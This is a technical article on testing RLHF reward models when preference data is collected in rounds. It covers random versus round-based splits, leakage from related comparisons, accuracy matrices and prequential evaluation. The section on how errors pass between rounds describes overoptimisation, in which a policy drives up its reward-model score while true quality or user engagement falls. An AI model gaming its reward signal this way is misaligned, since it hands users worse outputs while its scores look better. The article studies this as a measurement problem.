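# Testing reward models when preference data is collected in rounds

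## How preference data is collected in rounds and how reward models are tested

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as the response's score. Developers fit it to human judgements so that the responses people prefer score higher, and then train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers rely on human judgements because nobody can write a formula for what makes a good answer, but people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

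While a policy trains, the reward model scores far more responses than people could read, so developers need a way to measure its mistakes. They usually leave some human judgements out of the reward model's training data, then count how often its scores agree with them. This count is informative if the held-out judgements resemble the ones the reward model will face next. But many developers collect judgements in rounds, with a newer policy writing the responses each time, so the held-out judgements resemble the next ones less.

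### From a comparison to a score

Preference data consists of comparisons, each with a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response a person preferred. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn and could mark how strong their preference was. The team discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference and ignored preference strength in the rest.

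To turn wins and losses into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every response has a score r, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ gives 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises above the other. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes this model as a useful approximation that may not capture the full complexity of human preference. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), and training reduces the average loss.

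Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Response A gives four steps, response B recommends a dry cleaner, and the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is σ(0.8), or about 0.69. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeller chose B, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and training moves the two scores towards each other.

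Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score, so guessing yields 50%. It is cruder than the loss because it ignores the size of the score difference. In the example, the reward model is counted as correct if the label is A and wrong if it is B, and the same would be true if it had scored A at 0.41 and B at 0.40. Noise in the labels also limits the accuracy a reward model can reach. If 0.8 is the right difference, about 31 in 100 labels on pairs like this one will favour B, and even a reward model with perfect scores will get those wrong.

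### The collection loop

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy, and note that in practice developers repeat the sequence. One round goes like this:

1. The current policy, or a set of policies, writes two responses to each of a batch of prompts.
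2. People label which response they prefer.
3. The developer adds the new comparisons to the old ones and trains a new reward model on them.
4. The developer trains a new policy to score well on the new reward model, and goes back to the first step with it.

In the third and fourth steps, Anthropic trained new models each time on the enlarged pool rather than continuing with the old ones. Meta did something similar over six rounds for its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained each new reward model on all the preference data available at the time. It trained the policy mainly on the latest batches, using direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without using a reward model.

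According to *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), developers collect labels in large batches, rather than updating the reward model and the policy after each label, because updating a large language model is expensive. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) notes that shorter periods between updates improve the policy more but require training more models. Its own algorithm avoids this retraining by adjusting the reward model and the policy incrementally as labels arrive.

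Commercial arrangements also encourage collection in rounds. Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023 both described a roughly weekly cycle. Lambert reports that data vendors now typically deliver in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a smaller contract of around $500,000. Buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions. The early weeks are largely for calibration, and teams expect to discard a larger share of those batches than of later ones. They hope to see the data improving the model by week four or five. If it does not, they may have to keep collecting comparisons of outputs from a policy they have little faith in, because the vendor has already scheduled the labellers.

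Teams accept this partly because they want on-policy data, meaning responses from the policy they are now training. Data from any other source is off-policy. Lambert points out that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" more loosely than reinforcement learning researchers do, to cover responses from the current family of models, not just the latest checkpoint. By the strict definition, most of the pool in a late round is off-policy.

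Researchers who cannot afford repeated human labelling simulate the rounds of data collection. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a much larger "gold" reward model supplies the labels. The experimenters can then check a policy against the same preferences that produced the data, which is impossible with human labellers. However, the simulation omits the effects of labeller fatigue and new instructions.

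### Why a random split is the usual test

Examples are independent and identically distributed (iid) when each one is drawn separately from the same distribution. If comparisons are iid, a developer can shuffle them, train a reward model on most of them and test it on the rest. Accuracy on the test comparisons then differs from expected accuracy on next month's comparisons only by sampling noise, which shrinks as the test set grows.

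Setting aside a few per cent of the labels for testing also costs almost nothing. The obvious alternative is to train a policy against the reward model and have people judge the policy's responses. Casper and colleagues call this expensive and noisy, and say the results also depend on the training algorithm, the amount of compute and other settings unrelated to the reward model. Anthropic normally used 95% of its data for training and 5% for testing. The pool it split already mixed responses from its starting model with responses selected with the help of an early reward model.

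Preference data collected in rounds violates the iid assumption in two ways. Comparisons from the same conversation are not independent. The Anthropic conversations yielded about four comparisons each, which share a topic, a labeller and much of their text. The distribution of the data also changes from one round to the next.

### What changes between rounds

The most obvious change is in the responses. Anthropic first used a language model with no preference training, then a system that usually generated 16 responses and kept the one its reward model scored highest, and then a succession of RLHF policies. Such policies can end up very different from the initial policy. Dong and colleagues, citing Anthropic's training curves, put the average ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and under the initial one above e^25, or about 72 billion. The standard measure of this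 difference, the KL divergence, is the average logarithm of that ratio over the trained policy's responses, expressed in nats.

Prompts change too, sometimes by design. As Llama 3 improved, Meta had annotators write more complex prompts aimed at its weak spots. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in Meta's social apps; after launch, the team drew fresh prompts from live user traffic for each version. Conversations would shift even if users never changed, because the prompt in a multi-turn chat includes everything the policy has said so far. Two people who ask different policy versions the same opening question will have different conversations by the third turn.

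Annotators and their instructions can also change during a project. Bai and colleagues warn that their pool of crowdworkers was not fixed and that its quality probably rose over time. They also suspect that workers who had done the task many times drifted towards more esoteric conversations. For tool use, Meta started Llama 3's annotators on single turns, then moved them to whole dialogues and finally to multi-step tasks and data analysis. Nie and colleagues revised their questions to annotators in response to user feedback, new features such as image generation, and failures they had noticed.

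Finally, developers choose which pairs to label and which to keep. For Llama 3, Meta showed annotators responses from two different models and kept only pairs in which one response was clearly better. Nie and colleagues removed pairs whose responses differed too much in, for example, length or number of emojis. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models. It reports concentrating votes on models of similar strength, where the ranking was least certain. The site later adopted an adaptive rule. Even a fixed rule can have changing effects. If a better policy produces more near-ties, a fixed cut-off will discard more pairs.

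### Covariate shift and preference drift

These changes fall into two kinds, and the difference affects what a developer should do about old data. Covariate shift is a change in the prompts and responses that occur, while people still judge any given pair as before. Preference drift is a change in how people judge the same pair.

If a policy starts writing longer answers while labellers' views on length stay the same, the result is covariate shift. The old labels are still correct, but they apply to answers the policy no longer writes. Preference drift occurs when labellers' criteria change, for example when they get new instructions to favour brevity while the policy stays the same. A pair from the first round would now get the opposite label, so its old label is misleading.

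Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, represent drift by adding time to the Bradley–Terry model. The score r(x, a) of response a to prompt x becomes r(x, a, t), while the distribution of prompts stays fixed. The causes they list include new information, a change in who is answering, and social influence. To correct for drift, they give older comparisons exponentially less weight in training. This is reasonable under drift, but under pure covariate shift it would discount labels that are still correct.

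New responses and prompts produce covariate shift, while new labellers and instructions can produce drift. Selection can resemble either. A filter on length depends only on the responses, so it changes only which pairs occur, as in covariate shift. A filter on the strength of the labeller's preference depends on the judgement itself. Tightening it between rounds can resemble drift by changing the mix of labels on a given kind of pair, even though the labellers' judgements haven't changed.

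Covariate shift can hurt a reward model even if every label is still valid. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to misspecification, meaning that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. The parameters that fit best on one policy's responses are then generally not the best for another's, and even unlimited data from the first policy would not fix this. When data is limited, the reward model has also been trained on few responses like the new policy's.

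### How one round's errors reach the next

The reward model is one cause of the shift in data between rounds, because the next policy learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly. Casper and colleagues describe how features that the reward model overrates become more common in later data, while features that it underrates disappear. In many other prediction problems, the data shifts for reasons unrelated to the model.

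Suppose a reward model scores bulleted lists too highly, and the policy trained against it learns to use them everywhere. In the next round, both responses in most pairs contain lists, so a labeller who dislikes lists can't show it by choosing one response over the other. The error therefore persists even though every label is honest. Bai and colleagues collected comparisons from several snapshots of the policy at once, partly because they were worried about this loss of variety.

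Overoptimisation means training a policy so far on a reward model that its score keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an early example from Atari games, where the game's own score measures true quality. The researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score on the reward model climbed while its score in the game collapsed.

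Bai and colleagues looked for the same effect without new human labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in policy training but later diverged, with the model used for training giving the higher scores. They caution that reward models built from similar data may make the same errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than disagreement.

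In a more recent case, from a live product, Nie and colleagues tracked how often their reward model preferred a new version's responses to the previous version's. For version 12, this rate was 70.7% on prompts from user traffic, where successful versions had typically stayed between 50% and 65%, but only 43.7% on internal prompts. When they tested version 12 on real users, how regularly people engaged rose by only 0.05%, and the amount of engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Engagement is a narrow measure of quality, but it was the team's goal. They now try to keep the rate below 65%.

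The usual way to keep a reward model reliable as the policy changes is to collect new labels, but it is hard to decide when. Casper and colleagues note that collecting them too often wastes information in the existing labels, while waiting too long lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. They add that overoptimisation is hard to detect during training without labelled comparisons from the region the policy is exploring. A test set drawn from earlier rounds may contain very few of these comparisons.

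## What accuracy on a random split of pooled rounds measures

Suppose a developer pools K rounds of comparisons, sets aside a random 5% for testing and trains a reward model on the rest. Let w_k be round k's share of the pool and a_k the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from that round. A comparison drawn at random from the pool comes from round k with probability w_k, and the reward model then gets it right with probability a_k. Accuracy on the random test set therefore estimates

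A_pool = w_1·a_1 + w_2·a_2 + … + w_K·a_K.

Every round in this sum also supplied training data. But the developer next trains a new policy, using the reward model to score the responses that policy writes. Nobody labels such responses until round K+1. The success of the training depends on the accuracy for that round, a_(K+1), which isn't in the sum.

Because the shares add up to 1, the difference between the two quantities is

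a_(K+1) − A_pool = w_1·(a_(K+1) − a_1) + … + w_K·(a_(K+1) − a_K).

The difference between accuracy on round K+1 and accuracy on the pooled split is zero if round K+1 comes from the same mixture as the pool, for instance because the developer reuses the same policies and prompts in the same proportions. It is also zero if the reward model is equally accurate on every round, or if the differences between rounds cancel out. It can be positive if the next round has simpler prompts or pairs with more obvious winners, in which case the pooled figure is too low.

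As long as the test comparisons are unrelated to the training ones, the random split gives an unbiased estimate of A_pool. It is a mistake to treat this as an estimate of accuracy on future rounds. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) count this kind of mismatch between the test data and the data of interest as a form of data leakage, which covers errors where a test gives a misleading score because of how researchers collected or divided the data. They gathered reviews that had found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers in all. One type on their list is a test set containing data from before the training set. A random split of pooled rounds always has some of this, because the reward model is tested on comparisons from round 1 after training on comparisons from round 3.

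A reward model's accuracy can fall within a single training run. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a policy to write critiques while a second model scores them, and compares a frozen scoring model with one that is kept updated. The two had similar accuracy at the start, so a test then would have rated them about equal. As the policy trained, the frozen model gradually got worse, while the updated one kept its accuracy. Accuracy here meant agreement with an automatic similarity score, so the result is weak evidence about human labels.

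### An example with three rounds

In this invented example, a developer collects 40,000 comparisons in round 1, 40,000 in round 2 and 20,000 in round 3. After each round, the developer trains a new reward model on everything collected so far. The table gives each model's accuracy on comparisons it did not train on.

| Training data | Test on round 1 | Test on round 2 | Test on round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
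| Round 1 | 74% | 64% | 58% |
| Rounds 1–2 | 75% | 71% | 60% |
| Rounds 1–3 | 75% | 71% | 66% |

The rounds make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the pool, so for the latest model a random split reports

0.4 × 75 + 0.4 × 71 + 0.2 × 66 = 71.6%.

The developer has trained policies with two earlier reward models, and later labels show how accurate those models were on the responses that followed. After round 1, a random split would have given 74%, but the first model scored 64% on round 2. After round 2, with the two rounds equal in size, a random split would have given 73%, but the second model scored 60% on round 3. The 64% and 60% are next-round accuracies, which the developer can measure only on a round collected after all the training data. The latest model's accuracy on round 4 is unknown, but these results give no reason to expect 71.6%.

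A bigger test set would make the accuracy estimate more precise, but it would still contain no responses from the next policy, so it would not measure accuracy on them. With 5,000 unrelated test comparisons, the 95% confidence interval around 71.6% runs from about 70.4% to 72.8%. With 50,000, it would be within half a point of 71.6%.

The latest model's within-round accuracy on round 3, 66%, is closer to the two next-round results than 71.6% is. But this model trained on most of round 3, and the model that hadn't seen any of it scored 60%. The six-point difference comes from training on the same policy's responses, an advantage the reward model won't have in round 4.

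The gap isn't constant, so subtracting a standard allowance from the random-split figure won't reliably correct it. In the example, the gap grew from 10 points to 13. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) reports measured gaps in AUC for models that predict clicks. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen click above a randomly chosen non-click, so it works much like pairwise accuracy. For one training period, AUC on a random split was 1.4 to 1.6 points higher than on the nearest later day. For another period, tested on days further ahead, the gap ranged from 0.9 to 1.9 points. The paper attributes the size of the gap to the particular days and training window. Clicks on consecutive days probably differ far less than responses from successive policies, and the gaps that Nie and colleagues found between batches of preference data are much larger.

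### How the mix of rounds moves the pooled figure

The weights in the formula are the sizes of the rounds, which depend on budgets and schedules. A developer can therefore change the pooled accuracy by changing the round sizes, even if the reward model's accuracy on each round stays the same.

Suppose the latest model's accuracies stay at 75%, 71% and 66%, but the developer adds 100,000 more comparisons from the round 1 policy because they are cheap to collect. Round 1 then makes up 70% of the pool, and the pooled accuracy is 73.3%. If the developer instead discards three-quarters of the original round 1 data as out of date, the pooled accuracy is 70.1%. On a chart of reward model accuracy over time, the first change would look like progress and the second like a setback.

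A better reward model can get a lower score if the pool has shifted towards recent data. Suppose a new model is one point more accurate than the old one on every round, at 76%, 72% and 67%, but those rounds now make up 10%, 30% and 60% of the pool. Its pooled accuracy is 69.4%, compared with 71.6% for the old model on the old pool.

The remedy is to report accuracy and the number of test comparisons for each round, or to keep each round's weight fixed when tracking a single number over time. Per-round accuracy is noisier than pooled accuracy. In the example, a random 5% of the pool contains only about 1,000 comparisons from round 3, so the 66% accuracy on that round has a margin of error of about three points either way.

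### Related comparisons on both sides of the split

So far we have assumed that the test comparisons are unrelated to the training ones. In practice, labellers often produce several comparisons from one prompt or conversation, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, found that comparisons sharing responses could cause overfitting. To collect comparisons faster, they had labellers rank four to nine responses to each prompt. Every pair of responses in a ranking makes a comparison, so four responses yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. When the team shuffled all of these into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass. Each response appeared in three to eight comparisons, so the model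 trained on it that many times per pass. Putting all the comparisons from a prompt into one training example stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on validation data. Lambert points out that averaging the loss over each prompt's comparisons also stops prompts with many responses from dominating it.

Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so no user's prompts were in both the training and validation sets. With a random split of comparisons, the overfitting might have been much harder to notice. For example, a labeller might rank A above B and B above C. If A–B and B–C are in the training set and A–C is in the test set, a reward model that has memorised the order gets the test comparison right.

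Conversations can reveal the answer more directly. In the conversations that Bai and colleagues collected, crowdworkers continued from the reply they chose, so the winner at the first turn is part of the prompt at the second. If the second turn is in the training set and the first is in the test set, the reward model has been trained on text that includes the winning reply but not the losing one. This would happen often if a developer split such data by comparison rather than by conversation. With four comparisons per conversation and 5% of comparisons held out, the chance that a test comparison has no other comparison from its conversation in the training set is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. How much accuracy this adds depends on how much the reward model memorises.

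*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) reports an extreme case on Anthropic's public data. Kirin trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the preferred reply from a language model's internal activations. In the first version of the paper, each pair appeared twice, once in each order, and Kirin split the rows at random. One probe scored 84.5%, partly because its test set contained reversed copies of its training rows. The figure is 61.5% in the corrected version, which keeps both copies of a pair on the same side of the split and also fixes how the code shortens long conversations.

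Another of Kirin's probes judged one reply at a time and scored 21.75%, far below chance. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply from the same pair was in the training set with the opposite label, and the probe tended to give both replies the same label. So leakage can also lower a score. Kirin's probes are weak classifiers and the leak was unusually complete, so leakage would probably change a reward model's score much less.

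To prevent leakage, a developer can randomly assign whole groups of related comparisons to the training or test set. Ouyang and colleagues grouped by user, removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and kept at most 200 prompts per user. Near-duplicates can be very common in real traffic. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one prompt template in 81,196 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The paper removed near-duplicates and split the data by user, after which the opening prompts in the two sets had a 4.19% overlap in seven-word sequences.

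Confidence intervals need the same grouping, because four comparisons from one conversation carry less information than four from separate conversations. In a companion paper, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), Kirin calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole questions rather than individual answers.

A random split also usually puts the same labellers in both the training and test sets. Ouyang and colleagues tested the effect by dividing their labellers into five groups, training reward models on four groups and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out labellers and 72.4% for those in the training set. The difference is small, but it matters to a developer who is about to switch to a new vendor's labellers.

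How strictly to separate training and test data depends on what the reward model will score. Kapoor and Narayanan allow dependence between the two if it will also exist in use. Bai and colleagues trained policies on 137,000 prompts from their comparisons and 369,000 written by a language model. For the reused prompts, a realistic test would use new responses to prompts the reward model was trained on, so a test on entirely new prompts might be slightly too strict. Overlap in the responses is harder to justify, because a new policy will rarely repeat an old response word for word.

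### How the public HH-RLHF data is split

Anthropic's comparisons, published as HH-RLHF, are a common test bed for reward models. According to the README, the helpfulness data has three tranches (starting models, selected responses and updated policies), each with its own training and test sets. The harmlessness data comes only from the starting models. *CLHA* (2024), which proposes a method for training language models on preferences, lists the sizes, and the last column is calculated from them.

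| Subset | Training comparisons | Test comparisons | Share of all test comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, starting models | 42,537 | 2,312 | 27% |
| Helpfulness, starting models | 43,835 | 2,354 | 28% |
| Helpfulness, selected responses | 52,421 | 2,749 | 32% |
| Helpfulness, updated policies | 22,007 | 1,137 | 13% |

Researchers often pool these subsets. *CLHA* merged the four training sets and drew 280 validation examples at random from all the test data. Kirin tested one model on all 8,552 test comparisons. Comparisons from the updated policies make up only 13% of a single accuracy over that pool, although their responses are the closest to what a further round would have contained. More than a quarter of the pool is harmlessness data, for which crowdworkers answered a different question, namely which reply was more harmful.

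Anthropic kept the test sets separate, so anyone can calculate accuracy for each tranche. If the reward model was trained on all three tranches, these are still within-round accuracies. Training on the first two and testing on the third would measure next-round accuracy.

Anthropic does not state in the README whether all turns of a conversation went to the same side of the split. Users can check by searching the training files for the opening messages of the test conversations. Kirin's corrected split divides the training data by pair, so two turns of one conversation could still end up on opposite sides.

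### What random splits are still good for

A random split draws training and test comparisons from the same rounds, so the new policy can't explain a poor score. If a reward model gets 90% of its training comparisons right and 71.6% of the held-out ones, it has probably overfitted. A similar drop on next-round data could come from overfitting, the shift between rounds, or both. A random split is a reliable check for overfitting only if related comparisons stay on the same side of it, because leakage hides overfitting.

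Bugs are also easier to find on familiar data. Kirin found that a 384-token limit was cutting off the ends of long conversations, where the two replies are. In 615 of 8,000 held-out pairs, this made the two inputs identical. Another 34 pairs already had identical texts, and the code counted all 649 ties as errors. Counting ties as half right raised accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%. If a new policy wrote longer answers in a later round, the same bug in a reward model would cut off more conversations, and the fall in accuracy would be easy to mistake for the effect of unfamiliar responses.

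A random sample of known rounds is also suitable for measuring label noise. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. If labellers are interchangeable, the highest achievable accuracy is between 72.6% and about 84%. The lower limit applies if labellers all agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, and the upper limit applies if the rate of disagreement is the same for every pair.

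Noise in the test labels can hide a real improvement. Nie and colleagues had three annotators label each pair in a set drawn from user traffic, then trained reward models on the pairs where all three agreed. On a test set with one randomly chosen label per pair, one such model scored 59.02%, and a baseline without this training scored 59.01%. On test pairs with unanimous labels, the model scored 70.86% and the baseline 66.84%. They concluded that single labels were too noisy to tell the models apart. But unanimous pairs are easier than average, so the 70.86% is useful for comparing models but too high as an estimate of accuracy on all pairs. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar problem in autism research, where leaving out borderline cases made a diagnostic model look better than it was.

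Developers can also use random splits to compare reward models on known data, for example when choosing a model size or a learning rate. The ranking may not hold on later data. *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of prediction tasks on tabular data, tested four kinds of model on both random and later test sets, and they ranked differently on the two. A random split is good enough for discarding clearly bad options, but choosing between options with similar accuracy requires a test on later rounds.

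However, holding back the newest data while building a model can make the model worse. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports that models built with a simple time-based split generally performed worse than those built with a random one. One explanation it investigates is training lag, where the model learns only from older data because the latest data is reserved for validation. The paper also proposes a better time-based split that performs about as well as the random one. In the three-round example, leaving round 3 out of training lowers accuracy on that round by six points. A developer might therefore test on round 3 first, then train the final reward model on all three rounds and use a small random sample to check that nothing went wrong.

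Finally, accuracy on held-out comparisons from old rounds shows whether a reward model has kept what it learned from those rounds. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how changes in data over time affect neural networks, held out 30% of each period's data to check this and used the results as the baseline for measuring how far accuracy fell on later periods. In the three-round example, accuracy on round 1 rises from 74% to 75% as later rounds are added to the training data, so the newer comparisons have not made the model worse on round 1.

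## How to split by round and by policy version

A developer who keeps the rounds separate can check how accurate past reward models were each time the policy changed. The basic test is to train a reward model on rounds 1 and 2 only, then measure its accuracy on round 3, whose labels the developer already has. Doing this for every round takes five steps:

1. For each comparison, record which policy version wrote each response, the date, where the prompt came from, who labelled the pair and which rule selected it for labelling.
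2. Group related comparisons, such as those from one conversation, so that a split never separates them.
3. Before training on a new round, set aside a random sample of its groups for good. This is the round's test slice.
4. Train a reward model on all the data so far, leaving out every test slice, and measure its accuracy on each slice. Test the earlier reward models on the newest slice as well.
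5. Report accuracy on rounds that came after the training data separately from accuracy on rounds that supplied some of it.

### Keeping records and setting data aside

Developers need to record the round and policy version from the start, because they can rarely reconstruct them later. *TabReD* reviewed 100 datasets used to compare models on tabular data. Leaving aside those with other flaws, it found 53 that may have drifted over time, but only 15 of them had the timestamps needed to test models on later data.

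Each response needs its own policy version label, since the two responses in a pair can come from different models and the date may not identify either. Nie and colleagues, for example, drew some responses from a pool of policies and produced others by prompting a model to rewrite existing text. The version matters because the reward model that fits best depends on which policy wrote the responses. According to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a preference model, which reads both responses together and predicts which one is preferred, avoids this dependence in the ideal case. With limited data, a preference model can also depend on the policy, so it needs the same tests.

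Selection rules can change a reward model's measured accuracy even when the policy stays the same. Nie and colleagues limited any one character to 3% of the conversations they kept, required at least 10% to be first turns, and pruned prompts that were too similar. If a team relaxed such a limit between rounds, the reward model would be tested on a different mix of conversations. Numbering each version of the rules makes the change easy to find.

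The same user or prompt can also appear in several rounds. One way to keep it in the same split is to map its identifier to a number between 0 and 1 with a fixed hash function, and assign it to the test slice if the number is below 0.05. A user assigned to the test slice in round 1 will then be assigned to it again in round 3.

After freezing a slice, the developer should not apply new training-data cleaning rules to it. Otherwise, two reward models' scores on "round 2" may be based on different comparisons. If the developer corrects wrong labels in a slice, they need to rescore every reward model on it.

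### Reading the accuracy matrix

The result of the fourth step is an accuracy matrix, in which the entry in row i and column j is the accuracy on round j of the reward model trained on rounds 1 to i. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, a benchmark for prediction tasks that change over time, define the same kind of table. They summarise it with each model's average accuracy over the next few periods and its accuracy in the worst of them. Here is the invented three-round example again, with the type of each entry:

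| Training data | Test on round 1 | Test on round 2 | Test on round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74% (within-round) | 64% (next-round) | 58% (two rounds ahead) |
| Rounds 1–2 | 75% (within-round) | 71% (within-round) | 60% (next-round) |
| Rounds 1–3 | 75% (within-round) | 71% (within-round) | 66% (within-round) |

Each row shows one reward model's accuracy as the policy changes. The model trained on round 1 falls from 74% to 64% and then to 58%, losing most of its advantage over guessing within two rounds. Some of that fall may come from harder pairs, though, because the rounds contain different comparisons.

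Reading down a column avoids that problem, because every reward model is tested on the same comparisons. In the round 3 column, adding 40,000 comparisons from round 2 raises accuracy from 58% to 60%. Adding another 20,000 from round 3 raises it from 60% to 66%, which is three times the gain from half as many comparisons. To check that the source of the data matters and not just the amount, the developer can train extra reward models on equal numbers of comparisons from each set of rounds.

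The diagonal, from 74% to 71% to 66%, is each reward model's accuracy on the newest round in its training data. Both the reward model and the test change between entries, so a fall along the diagonal could have many explanations. The entries just to the right of the diagonal, 64% and 60%, are the next-round accuracies. They come closest to the conditions for using the latest reward model in round 4.

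### What each kind of split can answer

Rounds are only one way to divide the data. A time split uses a cut-off date, a policy-version split holds out everything involving one checkpoint, and a prompt-grouped split holds out a random set of prompts, conversations or users.

| Split | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Time | How accurate is the reward model on the next period's data, with all the changes that come with it? |
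| Leave one policy version out | How accurate is it on responses from a policy missing from its training data? |
| Prompt-grouped | How accurate is it on new prompts, with responses from familiar policies? |

Only the time split follows the order in which a developer gets the data. *Validation strategies for target prediction methods*, a review of models that predict how drugs interact with proteins, recommends treating it as a simulation of deploying a finished model. But the policy, the prompts and the labellers may all change at the cut-off, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show what caused it.

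Leaving out one policy version at a time gives a result for every version, including the earliest. If the reward model scores about 68% on six versions and 57% on the other, the developer knows to read the responses from that version. But when version 4 is held out, the training data includes responses from version 5, which did not exist when version 4 was new. A reward model trained on versions from before and after the held-out one probably has an easier task than one trained only on earlier versions, so this result should not be used as an estimate of next-round accuracy. The training data must also exclude every pair with a response from the held-out version, even if the other response comes from a different version.

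A reward model doesn't always lose accuracy on data from an unfamiliar policy, because a new policy can produce material that is easier to judge. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests reward models that judge web pages from recordings of an automated agent using them. One model, trained on recordings from a simple heuristic agent, agreed with the preference labels 67.95% of the time on that agent's recordings and 68.85% of the time on recordings from an agent that worked iteratively. This result comes from a single reward model, and the agents gathered evidence about the pages rather than writing them.

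Prompt-grouped splits keep every policy in both the training and test data, so they are useful for measuring how much a reward model relies on familiar prompts. To combine this with a split by round, a developer can score the next-round test set separately on prompts that do and don't appear in the training data.

### When several checkpoints are in use at once

In live products, policy versions overlap, so a single round can contain responses from more than one version, and splitting by date may not give the same result as splitting by version. For each update, Nie and colleagues ran an A/B test, which randomly assigned users to the new version or the current one. They typically gave each version 10% of traffic and measured the results over a week, so that week's logs contained responses from both.

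Suppose the latest week supplies 4,000 comparisons of responses from version 3 and 1,000 from version 4, and the reward model is 70% accurate on the version 3 comparisons and 60% accurate on the version 4 comparisons. Its overall accuracy on the time split is 68%. A developer about to continue training version 4 needs the 60% figure, but the overall result hides it because most of the week's data came from version 3, whose responses were already in the reward model's training data.

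Splitting by version alone can miss a drop in performance caused by a change in labellers, instructions or topics. Versions 3 and 4 were in use during the same week, so the training and test data share all three.

When policy versions overlap in time, recording both the version and the date helps separate their effects on accuracy. If accuracy differs between the two versions within one week, the difference mainly reflects the responses, because the labellers and instructions are the same. If it differs for version 3 between two weeks, the policy is the same, so the difference reflects prompts, labelling or selection. Random assignment makes the users in an A/B test comparable, but their conversations still diverge after the first turn.

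### Testing each comparison before training on it

The next-round entries test a reward model on data that the developer will soon add to its training set. Doing this for every new comparison is called test-then-train, or prequential evaluation. The reward model scores each new comparison, and the developer records whether the model was right before adding the comparison to the training data, so every label is used for both testing and training.

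The name "prequential" comes from the statistician A. P. Dawid, who set out the approach in a 1984 review of statistical theory, *Present Position and Potential Developments*. *Prequential probability*, by Dawid and Vovk, describes its central idea as judging a method by how well it repeatedly forecasts the next observation. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of a dataset and tests on the rest, lets comparison 1 help predict comparison 2 and vice versa. *Prequential Analysis* points out that two comparisons can't both help predict each other when every forecast uses only earlier data.

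In the running example, suppose the developer scores all of rounds 2 and 3 before training on them. The round 1 model gets 64% of 40,000 comparisons right, and the rounds 1–2 model gets 60% of 20,000 right. The prequential accuracy is

(0.64 × 40,000 + 0.60 × 20,000) / 60,000 = 62.7%.

Blum, Kalai and Langford (1999), in *Beating the Holdout*, proved that this kind of estimate can be as trustworthy as one from a conventional test set. In their version, called progressive validation, the learning algorithm runs again after each test example. If the data are drawn independently from one distribution, the usual error bounds hold as if all the test examples had stayed out of training. The estimate applies to the average of the models produced, not to the last one.

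The extra training data can greatly improve accuracy. Blum and colleagues simulated a learner that had to find which one of many yes-or-no features determined the label. Its accuracy stayed close to 50% until it had ruled out most of the features, then rose quickly. Progressive validation produced much more accurate models than the ordinary procedure, which never trained on its test examples.

Preference data isn't independent, because earlier labels shape the policy and may influence which pairs the developer collects. The error bound still holds. Let X_i be 1 if the reward model gets comparison i right and 0 otherwise. Let p_i be the probability of a right answer given everything that happened earlier, including the labels so far, the current policy and the rule for picking the next pair. Given that history, X_i − p_i is zero on average, so the running total of these differences is a martingale,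 meaning its expected next value is always its current value.

Each difference lies in an interval of length 1, so the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives, for n comparisons and any ε > 0,

P(|(X_1 − p_1) + … + (X_n − p_n)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2ε²/n).

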